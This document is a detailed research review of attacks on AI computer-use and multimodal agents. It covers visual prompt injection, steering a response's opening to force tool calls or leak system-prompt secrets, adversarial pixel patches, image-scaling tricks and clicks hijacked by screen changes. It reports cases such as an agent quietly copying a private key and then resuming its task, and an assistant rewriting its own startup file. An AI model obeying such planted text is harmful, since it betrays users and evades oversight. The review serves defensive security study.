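Attack success depended much more on the action the attacker wanted than on the model. Text that encouraged the agent to wait, scroll or follow a link succeeded in up to 88 percent of cases. Attempts to make it go back, press and hold, or type the attacker's text succeeded least often. Success also varied by app. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded in 43 percent of cases on Amazon and 20 percent on TikTok, perhaps because Amazon's screens contain more text from users.

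Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the models took the same actions on the original screenshots. An agent may wait or scroll even on an unaltered screenshot, so some of the highest rates could include ordinary mistakes. Each test also ended after one action, so the results don't show whether an agent would notice its error on the next screen.

In a sample of 200 altered screenshots, how realistic the picture looked had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how many models it fooled. An attacker who posts a review doesn't need to imitate the app, because the app itself renders the review.

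### Plain commands against newer models

In a public contest held by the security company Gray Swan AI, 464 people attacked 13 leading models in tool use, coding and computer use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures combine the three settings, so they don't show how many of the successful attacks relied on the screen.

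In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested visual injections in isolation against models from 2026. In each of 100 cases, the user asks a question about a scanned document to which the attacker has added one line of text. The attacker wants the model to call a particular tool, such as one that pays a bill. The system prompt allows this tool only if the user explicitly asks for it. An attack succeeds only if the model makes a real call with the exact name and values the attacker chose, so a misspelling counts as a failure.

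The researchers first tried placing instructions in an image in the style of VPI-Bench, which describe the attacker's goal in ordinary language. These were a weak attack for a goal this exact, succeeding in 18 percent of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9 percent on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Opus 4.7. No other earlier type of visual attack they tried, including those that alter pixel values without using words, did better on these three models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

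### Steering the start of a response

Chen, Tsai and colleagues got much further with a different kind of request. Their injection shows the model the text that the attacker wants and asks it to begin its response with that text. To see why this differs from asking for a new task, it helps to look at how a language model writes. If *x* is everything in the input and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the tokens of the response, the model produces the whole response with probability

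*P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each token depends on the input and on what the model has already written.

For an injection that asks for a new task to succeed, the model must read the words, treat them as a command, prefer them to the user's request and work out how to carry them out. An injection that asks only for a particular opening to the response avoids most of these steps. The model can write that opening and still answer the user's question afterwards. If the opening is a tool call, the harness may execute it whatever the model writes next.

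The method also works when the attacker doesn't know the full text in advance, as when the goal is to extract a secret. The attacker supplies only the beginning of a sentence that would naturally end with the secret. The chance of a leak by this route is

*P*(leak) = *P*(opening) × *P*(secret | opening)

The last factor can be high even if the model would refuse a direct question, because finishing the sentence is now the most likely continuation. In a second set of 100 cases, the system prompt contained personal details and an instruction not to reveal them. With an automated search for better wording, the attack extracted the chosen detail in 90 percent of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99 percent on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain commands in the image never succeeded on any of the three models.

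For tool calls, the researchers measured what each part of the method added:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0% | 9% | 18% | 24% | 0% | 1% |
| Requested opening | 4% | 6% | 32% | 78% | 41% | 29% |
| Best of earlier wordings | 6% | 6% | 75% | 85% | 82% | 51% |
| With adaptive search | 47% | 47% | 85% | 96% | 100% | 85% |

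"Earlier wordings" means 32 phrasings based on successful attacks. Without any search, the requested opening made a large difference on the three open models but almost none on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On those two models, the search accounted for nearly all of the final 47 percent.

Part of the improvement from steering the opening may come from giving the model something to copy. Success requires an exact match, and the requested opening spells out the tool call with its exact values, while a plain command only describes the goal. Testing a plain command that included the same call would have separated the effect of copying from the effect of steering.

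### What the search requires

In each round of the search, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 32 versions of the injection, the target model responds to each, and Opus 4.6 scores the responses from 1 to 10. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. The search can run for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries to the target model, for each case. Among successful attacks, the median number of rounds was 17 for Claude Opus 4.7 (roughly 540 queries), 12 for GPT-5.5 and 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

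An attacker with an ordinary paid account could make that many queries, but the search also used the user's question and the user's model, and someone who plants a picture on a website may know neither. Chen, Tsai and colleagues therefore tested finished injections in new situations. With a different document and a different question, the injections succeeded in 30 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Injections developed on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 percent on Gemini. These rates are well below the original 47 and 85 percent but higher than those for plain commands.

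A determined search therefore overcame the weakness of commands in images on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only partly on the other two commercial models, which still resisted in about half the cases. The researchers did not run the same search with text injections, which might have done even better, so it is unclear whether the gap between text and images closed.

The set-up also probably helps the attacker more than computer use would, because the document image was part of the user's own message. A harness often returns screenshots as tool output, which ranks below the user's messages in an instruction hierarchy. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect their attack to be less effective in tool output, but they did not test this.

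The attacker could also choose where in the image to write. All the main results come from a line of text at the very top. With the line in the centre of the page, the attack's success rate fell from 47 to 18 percent on Claude Opus 4.7, from 47 percent to zero on GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 63 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a screenshot of a whole desktop, the operating system or the browser usually occupies the top, and a stranger's review or advertisement appears further down.

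### Text too faint for people to notice

A user who is watching the screen can step in if the injected text is visible, so an attacker would prefer text that only the model can read. How well this works varies widely between models. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues reduced the contrast until the injection nearly blended into the page, the attack's success rate fell to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but was still 77 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small type cut the rate to 5 to 7 percent on Claude and GPT-5.5, but only to 76 percent on Gemini. The ability to read faint or small text is useful in a computer use agent, but here it also let Gemini read an instruction that a person would probably have missed.

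Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack of this kind on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in October 2025. Comet lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers put instructions on a page in a colour close to the background. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant treated the faint words as commands and could use its browser tools to follow them. If the user is logged in to email or a bank, those tools can reach the accounts.

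It is unclear whether the model in this attack read the instruction as an image or as text. Chaikin and Sahib think Comet may have extracted the words from the image with text recognition before passing them to the model, but they could not check because Comet's code is not public. If so, the model read the instruction as text. In Liu and colleagues' test with OCR transcripts, planted commands were more effective in that form.

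The attack on the other target, the Fellou browser, worked with visible instructions. Fellou had some resistance to hidden instructions but treated the visible text of a page as trusted input. Asking it to open a website was enough to send that text to the model, even if the user had not asked for a summary. Both cases are demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

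### Adding an image to a text attack

The most striking result in *Repeat-After-Me* comes from a test of OpenClaw that used text and images together. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can take part in group chats on the messaging service Discord. The attacker is another member of the chat, who can send the assistant messages and pictures. OpenClaw wraps such messages in warnings and tells the model not to obey instructions from outside sources.

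The attacker wants to add a sentence to one of the files that OpenClaw loads into its system prompt every time it starts. The sentence might approve future access to a website. One successful attack can turn a stranger's message into an instruction with the highest authority, which remains in force until somebody notices and removes it. The researchers tested 100 versions of this goal in a simulation of OpenClaw. They counted an attack as a success only if the model made exactly the change the attacker wanted and wrote nothing else that might alert people in the chat.

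With text alone and the full budget of 1,600 queries, the attack never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a text message and an image, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on GPT-5.5 and 100 percent on Gemini. The researchers then sent one of the images with a message to a real OpenClaw assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The assistant changed the file, and a later message got it to download and run a script.

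These numbers do not show that images are a weaker point than text, because the researchers did not test the image without the message. The image alone might have succeeded in 90 percent of cases or in none. The message was meant to make the model treat what followed as coming from the assistant's owner, and a request in an image for a certain opening may work only once the model does so.

The two attacks also used different methods. The text search started with imitations of a finished conversation followed by a new user request, and developed those further. The combined attack kept its message fixed and searched for an image that steered the start of the response. Some of the jump from 0 to 90 percent could come from this change of method, and the same steering line might have worked as well if written as text. Testing the image alone and, separately, the steering line as text would settle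 this.

The experiment shows that a model can resist a long search for text attacks and still fail when the attacker adds a picture. A developer who had tested GPT-5.5 in this role with text attacks only would have concluded that it was safe. Conversely, Zhang, Yu and Yang found in their pop-up tests that adding a text description made a picture more effective. OpenClaw calls tools instead of operating a screen, so the test doesn't show how well this combination would work on a computer use agent.

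## Attacks hidden in pixel values

An adversarial perturbation contains no words, so a person or a text filter can't spot it the way they might spot a readable instruction on the screen. With access to a model's weights, researchers have used perturbations to make the model produce a chosen click or command almost every time, but these attacks have seldom worked on other models.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

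The attacker starts from the output they want, such as a line of code that opens a web page, and searches for pixel changes that make the model likely to write it. Attacks on computer use agents mostly share this objective:

minimize over *δ*: (1/*N*) Σ₍ₚ,ₛ,ₕ₎ −log *P*(*y*\* | *p*, *r*(*s* + *δ*), *h*)

subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*, and *δ*ᵢ = 0 outside *R*

Here *y*\* is the target output, *δ* the perturbation, *s* a screenshot, *p* a user's request and *h* the history of earlier actions. The function *r* resizes the screenshot for the model, and *N* is the number of combinations of request, screenshot and history that the attacker includes. *R* is the part of the screen the attacker controls, and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

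The loss, −log *P*, grows as the target becomes less likely. The bound *ε* keeps the picture looking normal, and many researchers set it at about 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker can't know what the user will ask or what else will be on the screen, so they average over many combinations of the two to find one perturbation that works in all those situations.

A neural network consists mostly of smooth operations, so anyone with the weights can calculate a gradient *g*ᵢ for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Changing each value by a small amount *δ*ᵢ changes the loss by about Σ *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. If no value may change by more than the bound *ε*, the attacker can reduce the loss by at most about *ε* Σ |*g*ᵢ|, by moving every value the full *ε* in the direction that lowers the loss. Each change has a tiny effect, but a picture of 300 by 300 pixels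 has 270,000 values, and the effects add up. Because the estimate holds only for small changes, attackers use projected gradient descent, which takes many short steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and moves any value that has passed the bound back to it.

Johnson and colleagues minimized a similar loss to compute their text triggers. However, following the gradient usually leads to a point between the vectors of real tokens, so they could use it only to suggest replacements to test. A string of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has two million possible single-token replacements. An image attacker adjusts every pixel value at once after one gradient calculation.

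### One altered product photograph

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, which contains copies of shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who controls one picture, which covers less than 5 percent of the page the agent sees. Some attacks are meant to give the agent a false belief about, for example, an item's colour or price. Others are meant to make it take an action, such as putting the item in the cart or leaving a comment.

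A program checks whether the attacker's goal has been reached. Every run starts on the page with the altered picture, so the results measure how often the attack succeeds once the agent has encountered it. They don't account for the chance that the agent would never reach that page.

The most effective attack targeted the captioner, a smaller model that some agents use to describe each picture in words for the main model. Captioners often have public weights. Wu and colleagues computed image perturbations that made the captioner write the attacker's text, which appeared in 92 percent of captions. Agents then reached the attacker's goal in 67 percent of tasks with GPT-4V and 31 percent with GPT-4o. In these runs the main model received the attack as a written caption, so the image served mainly to get the attacker's text into the model's input.

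Without a captioner to attack, the researchers turned to CLIP models, which are public models that represent pictures and text in a common space. They moved the picture towards the attacker's description and away from a true one, in the hope that GPT-4o would see it the same way. The benchmark also included planted text, which allows a rough comparison on GPT-4o:

| How the attack reached GPT-4o | Attack success rate |
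|---|---|
| Text planted in the attacker's listing | 40% |
| Altered picture, captioned by a model with public weights | 31% |
| Altered picture, captioned by GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| Altered picture, seen only in the screenshot | 10% |

Planted text worked best, and the altered picture worked worst when it could affect the agent only through the screenshot. The attackers had more freedom with the text, though, because they could write whatever worked best against GPT-4V, while the picture had to look unchanged. Much stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

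A simulation suggests that the screenshot was the hardest route to attack because the picture fills only part of the screen. The attack succeeded in 29 percent of trials when the picture took up the smallest share of the screen and in 55 percent when it took up the largest. Adding text that described the original picture lowered these rates to 13 and 38 percent. Phones may therefore be more vulnerable than desktops, because a picture fills more of the display.

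Some agents have a second model that judges the result and can trigger another attempt. With GPT-4o and the captioner attack, adding a judge that saw accurate captions lowered the attack's success rate from 31 to 25 percent. When the judge saw the attacker's captions instead, the rate rose from 31 to 36 percent, because the judge accepted more of the attacker's actions and rejected some legitimate ones.

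In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) later retested this kind of attack and a newer visual attack, Chameleon, on agents built on six models. They measured success only by what the browser did, and neither attack's success rate averaged more than 17.4 percent.

### Patches that dictate a program

Aichberger and colleagues wanted the model to write out a whole harmful program, which the harness would run at once, rather than form a false belief about a product and decide for itself what to do next. Their agent worked in a Windows test environment and used Llama 3.2 11B, which much stronger models have since replaced. They altered a patch that filled about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. The two target outputs were a 33-token program that overloaded the computer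 and a 52-token program that opened a pornographic website. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote the target exactly.

A patch computed for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. With new requests on the same screenshot, it worked 57 to 100 percent of the time when the model always chose its most likely token, and 31 to 66 percent of the time when the model sampled more randomly. It never worked on a new screenshot, even when only the arrangement of desktop icons or the neighbouring posts had changed.

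The researchers mostly solved this problem by averaging over every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots when they computed new patches. On requests and screenshots they had held back, the patches succeeded every time when the model always output the most likely token, and 75 to 90 percent of the time with freer sampling. After the researchers replaced the software that finds and labels elements on the screen, the patches succeeded 40 to 98 percent of the time with the most likely tokens.

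The patches also had some effect in the middle of a task, after the agent had opened a browser and found its own way to the social media site. On new screenshots, they succeeded in 42 percent of these runs for one target and 67 percent for the other. Patches designed to work across situations needed 20,000 to 28,000 optimization steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for patches designed for a single situation.

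### From the page to the screenshot

These tests added the patch directly to the screenshot. A real attacker can change only the page, and its colours may shift before they reach the agent. In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) attribute this shift to the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how a type of display should show each colour. When they computed perturbations on screenshots and then put them into web pages, the attack failed every time on all five models they tested.

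They fixed this by training a small neural network to imitate the colour conversion, which let gradients pass through it. In the objective, *s* + *δ* becomes *M*_d(*w* + *δ*), where *w* is the original page's pixels and *M*_d is the conversion on monitor *d*. The attacker can also average over several monitors, which slightly reduces the attack's success.

With this correction, the attack made the agent click a randomly chosen point in 96 to 98 percent of cases on UI-TARS 7B, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Pop-ups with readable instructions succeeded in only 3 to 35 percent. The comparison gave the pixel attack an advantage, because the researchers optimized each perturbation against the model under attack but used stock wordings for the pop-ups. All five models are small, and stronger ones have replaced them.

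Wang and colleagues computed each perturbation for a particular page, request and click. The perturbations still worked when the user reworded the request. On one set of pages with Gemma 3, for example, the success rate was 95.7 percent with reworded requests and 98.8 percent with the originals.

*WebInject* assumes that the attacker controls the page's source code, as a dishonest site administrator or an intruder would. The attacker adds code that redraws the page with altered pixels and leaves the real buttons, now transparent, on top. Such an attacker could also rewrite the forms and links directly, but the pixel attack keeps the page looking normal to human visitors. Wang and colleagues concede that their assumption may not hold for highly trusted sites such as Amazon, and they did not test commercial models.

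### Pictures that change when resized

Resizing an image usually hinders these attacks, but it can also enable them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once the system has shrunk them.

Software that shrinks a picture computes each new pixel *z* from nearby old pixels *x*ⱼ:

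*z* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

The weights *w*ⱼ are often unequal. In the simplest method, one old pixel has all the weight, so reducing a picture to a quarter of its width and height discards 15 of every 16 pixels. An attacker who changes only the pixels that are kept can spell out a message in the small version, while the discarded pixels keep the large version looking normal. Other methods spread the weight over more pixels, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

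Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Google Assistant, the Genspark assistant and several interfaces to Google's Gemini, including its command-line tool, web interface and Vertex AI Studio. In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded an innocent-looking picture and the assistant emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was configured to approve such actions automatically, and it didn't show the user the small picture. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the large picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits reports no success rates, and Google has since released stronger models.

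The picture contains readable words by the time the model receives it, so this is a visual prompt injection. The attacker needs to know the resizing method but not the model's weights. The company worked out the method for each product by sending test patterns through that product. The attack still depends on the model following the words, and many models resist commands in images.

The demonstrations used images that the system received as files. In a screenshot, the picture's position and the browser's zoom would also change which pixels have an effect, so the attack would probably be harder to use against a computer use agent.

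### From target string to damaged machine

An agent can output the attacker's text without doing any harm. In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues checked both the model's output and its effect on the computer. They tested each of five open models on 120 cases, which combined 15 harmful goals, two kinds of web page and four ordinary user tasks. The goals included copying a private login key, deleting a folder and stopping a security service. The attacker controlled one fixed region of the page and could change its pixel values by up to about 32 levels, twice the usual bound.

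The table shows how many cases got through each stage.

| Model | Wrote the target string | Harness accepted the action | Machine changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 of 120 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 of 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 of 120 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 of 120 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 of 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All five | 507 of 600 | 282 | 122 |

The overall rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

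0.845 × 0.556 × 0.433 ≈ 0.203

About 56 percent of the target strings led to an accepted action, and 43 percent of the accepted actions changed the machine. A study that reported only the first column would give a rate of 84.5 percent, four times the rate of actual damage. It would also rank UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the most vulnerable model, although that model never harmed the machine.

The models failed to carry out the attacks in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or broken commands, and EvoCUA-8B kept inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models tended to return to the user's task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Even an accepted command could fail because the wrong window was active or the steps came in the wrong order. Much of the protection comes from the models' incompetence and could disappear as agents improve. Qwen3.5-4B alone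 accounted for more than half of the 122 successful attacks, so the average success rate of 20 percent doesn't describe any of the five models well.

The drop from 507 to 282 has a second cause. Liu and colleagues appear to have taken the first measurement on stored screenshots, whereas the other two come from live runs. A real browser slightly alters a patch through rendering, cropping and compression, and some patches probably stopped working before the harness had any output to reject. The harness still accepted 282 actions, so patches trained on screenshots can work in a real browser, and the complete failure that Wang and colleagues found without colour correction doesn't happen on every machine.

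All four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typed commands. This helped the attacker because a harmful command was less out of place than it would be during a shopping task. In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the protected file to the attacker's folder and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have found nothing wrong.

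The patches were also extremely sensitive to position. A patch produced the target string in 11 of 12 trials at the position where it was trained, but in none of 96 trials across eight neighbouring positions. On an ordinary page, scrolling, a new banner or a different window size would move the picture further than that.

This weakness may arise because the researchers kept each patch in one place throughout training. Aichberger and colleagues overcame a similar sensitivity to the rest of the screen by averaging over screenshots, and an attacker could also average over positions. Han and colleagues varied the position and the neighbouring items while computing images that make an agent select the wrong element. They report an average success rate of 91.9 percent on open models.

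### Why perturbations rarely transfer

Except for the CLIP attack, all these perturbations required access to the weights of a model inside the agent. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so an attack on those models has to transfer from others. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested three ways of transferring attacks to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B).

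| Method | How it computes the image | Leaked a private detail | Made the exact tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE, from Wu and colleagues | Matches the image to the attacker's text in CLIP models | 0% on all six | 0% on all six |
| TransferEns | Makes several small open vision-language models write the target | 0% on all six | 0% on all six |
| CoTTA | Moves the image's internal representation towards the attacker's text and a picture of it | At most 1% | At most 10% |

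The researchers placed no limit on the pixel changes in the first two methods, so a need to keep the changes inconspicuous can't explain the zero success rates. They built TransferEns to check whether ARE had failed because it handles only low-resolution images, but TransferEns did no better. CoTTA's 10 percent success rate was against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced the three commercial models tested.

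The zero for ARE seems to conflict with the 10 and 19 percent that Wu and colleagues obtained on GPT-4o by a similar method, but both the models and the attack goals were different. An attacker who wants an agent to choose a certain product may only need the picture to look like something else, and different models probably interpret pictures in similar ways to some extent. In *Repeat-After-Me*, an attack counted as a success only if it produced an exact tool call or a particular secret. The zeros are strong evidence that perturbations can't easily make an unfamiliar model take a precise action, but weaker evidence on whether they could make it misjudge a picture.

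Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs is part of the explanation. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and a classifier with *K* categories has *K* possible outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*ᴸ possible outputs of length *L*, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 20.

But a large number of possible outputs doesn't make any one of them hard to produce. The same models often wrote an exact tool call when the image contained the instruction as readable text. The difficulty more plausibly comes from length, since each extra token gives two models another chance to diverge. The transfer that Han and colleagues report fits this explanation, because their images only have to change which element the agent picks, and that takes a much shorter target output.

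Models also differ in how they split text into tokens, format a conversation and choose among likely tokens, and Chen, Tsai and colleagues think that such small differences can prevent an attack from producing an exact output. The user's own request also makes the attack harder because it makes a different answer more likely.

Two results suggest that the main obstacle to transferring an attack between models lies deeper than their vocabularies. TransferEns used small models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families and still failed on larger models in the same families. Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch for three Llama 3.2 models together, and it succeeded on each at least 92 percent of the time. The patch failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, even though the tuned version was one of the three. Models in a family usually share a vocabulary,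 so token differences probably don't explain these failures. A perturbation seems to exploit details of how one set of weights turns pixels into vectors, and those details change with model size and further training.

Readable words don't depend on such details, which helps explain why the written injections that Chen, Tsai and colleagues developed on Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker without the victim model's weights is therefore much better off using words than hidden pixel patterns.

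### Agents whose weights are public

Failure to transfer protects only models with secret weights. Liu and colleagues attacked agents that anyone can download, and Aichberger and colleagues point out that developers commonly build agents on open models. An attacker can practise on an identical copy for as long as they like, with no company monitoring their queries, and then publish the finished image. A single patch can also work against several known models, as one did against the three Llama models, though it took about 74,000 optimization steps to make.

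Aichberger and colleagues argue that if computer use agents became as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that worked on one user in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the picture and spread it to other agents, though they did not build such a chain.

The argument from scale applies equally to a readable instruction, which an attacker can write without access to the model's weights and which transfers better between models. A perturbation is the better choice only when the attacker knows which open model the victims use and needs to avoid notice by people or text filters. Those conditions could hold when the target is a company that runs one well-known open agent on thousands of machines, but are less likely to hold when the targets are members of the public who use a mixture of commercial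 services.

The models in the successful white-box experiments were also mostly small. Those in *AgentHijack* and *WebInject* have 4 to 11 billion parameters, and the largest that Aichberger and colleagues attacked has 90 billion. Developers have since released much more capable open models, and computing gradients for the largest takes far more hardware. The method has no inherent size limit, though, and a more capable agent may be more likely to carry out the attacker's command correctly after writing it.

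Owners of open agents may gain some protection by training the model further on their own data. The Llama patch failed to carry over between two versions of one model that differed only in their training, so a modest change to the weights might break an attack computed on the public copy. Nobody has shown how much retraining that would take, and an attacker who obtained the new weights could compute another patch.

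## When the agent clicks the wrong thing

A computer use agent can ignore every planted instruction, stick to the user's goal and still do damage by clicking the wrong button. How easily this happens depends partly on how the agent specifies what to click.

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive an email. An agent that works from the page's structure can name the button it wants, "Archive", and the harness can check that name against a rule. A screenshot agent instead requests a click at coordinates such as (450, 320), which archives the email if the Archive button is there but deletes it if the Delete button is there.

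*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines Bind(*a*, *s*) as the element or value that an action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. If the action uses an element reference, Bind usually stays the same when the layout shifts, but if it uses coordinates, Bind is whatever is at that point when the click arrives.

### The visual confused deputy

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu and colleagues treat such mistakes as a security problem. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 description of a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. In the visual version, the model receives a screenshot *s*′ and chooses a click *a* = *f*(*s*′). The failure occurs when

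*e*_actual ≠ *e*_perceived

where *e*_perceived is the element the model meant to click and *e*_actual is the element at that point on the real display.

An agent can click the wrong thing because of a grounding error, because someone altered the screenshot before the model received it, or because the screen changed before the click arrived. Perfect visual perception would prevent only the grounding errors.

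Liu and colleagues demonstrate an attack that alters a screenshot of a mock dashboard for a security team. One button acknowledges an alert, which is routine, and another resets credentials, which only administrators should do. An attacker who has compromised the agent's runtime, or harness, uses it to swap the pictures of the two buttons in the screenshot, so a model that tries to acknowledge an alert would give the position of the reset button. Both pictures come from the real dashboard, so the altered screenshot has no visible flaw.

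The demonstration used a script in place of a model. The script clicked where a deceived model would presumably have clicked, and the dashboard opened the dialog for resetting credentials. The result confirms that a click at the swapped position hits the wrong button, but it doesn't show how often a model would click there.

A more basic objection is that an attacker who controls the runtime doesn't need to deceive the model. The runtime already sends the clicks, so it could press the reset button itself. The swap would help hide the attack, because the log would contain a normal-looking screenshot, a sensible explanation from the model and a click that matches both. An investigator would need a separate recording of the real display to find the discrepancy. The swap could also help an attacker who can't send clicks and controls only the route that screenshots take to the model. These advantages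 are real but narrow, and most potential attackers have neither kind of access.

### How often agents misclick

Liu and colleagues argue that the attack would pass for an ordinary mistake because agents already miss their intended target in 56.7 percent of actions, but they appear to have mistaken a task failure rate for a misclick rate. Their source, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), measured how many desktop tasks agents completed, how well they decided when to use software tools, and how many steps they took. It did not measure misclicks. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best single model, completed 43.3 percent of tasks when it could take up to 50 steps and use tools as well as the mouse. The other 56.7 percent are tasks it failed for any reason, including bad planning and running out of steps.

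The two rates can be very far apart. Claude 4 Sonnet took about 20 steps per task. Suppose that every step was a click, that one misclick ruined a task, and that nothing else ever went wrong. If each click independently hit its target with probability *p*, then

*p*²⁰ = 0.433, so *p* ≈ 0.96

A misclick rate of about 4 percent would then explain every failure. The true rate could be higher or lower, because agents recover from some misclicks and fail for many other reasons.

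ScreenSpot-Pro measures grounding directly by having a model locate an element in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), it has 1,581 samples from 23 applications. Liu and colleagues cite scores of 0.8 percent for GPT-4o and 43.6 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and conclude that grounding errors will persist for the foreseeable future. Those scores were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026.

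OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 92.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports a similar 93.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The software around the model also matters. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9 percent for the older GPT-5.5 when a program crops the screenshot in stages. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

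Agents have also become better at completing whole tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a related set of desktop tasks, lists completion rates of 43.9 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet in July 2025 and 86.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, though the newer model was allowed twice as many steps.

Small open models still miss often, especially when the target is an icon without a label. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that zooms in on promising parts of the screen. A Qwen3-VL model using this method scored 68.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro overall but only 40.6 percent on icons in computer-aided design software, up from 14.1 percent without it.

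None of these scores measures how much harm a miss would do. A stray click on an empty part of the window usually does nothing, while one on a neighbouring "Delete" button may be irreversible. An attacker who designs the page can choose what the neighbouring button does.

### A screen that changes after the screenshot

Even a perfectly aimed click can go wrong if the screen changes while the model is thinking. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If *s*_c is the state when the agent takes the screenshot and *s*_u the state when the click arrives, Jiang and colleagues define the vulnerability as

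*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u)

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The screen can change in that time even without an attack. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement that loads late can cover the place where an agent is about to click.

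Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. Their attacker controls only the website, which must keep working normally for human visitors. Some attacks changed the layout, such as by placing a subscription pop-up over the link to an article. Others changed only the information. For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price would rise from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. A third group involved time limits, such as a one-time password that expired before the agent submitted it.

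All ten agents failed when information changed or a time limit expired, and seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, direct their clicks at page elements, so if the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed in every case. For layout changes, how an agent specifies its clicks mattered more than whether it read text or looked at a screenshot.

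Xu tested changes on a desktop, with an attacker who could already run ordinary programs on the user's machine. The table shows how often the attacker captured the click.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

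Stronger models have since replaced all three. Qwen's result was zero because it clicked slightly below the hidden window, which Xu had placed where Claude usually clicked, and not because Qwen was cautious. The objection to the swapped buttons also applies here, though less strongly, because a program running on the user's machine can often do harm without the agent's help. The website attacker in the tests by Jiang and colleagues needs much less access.

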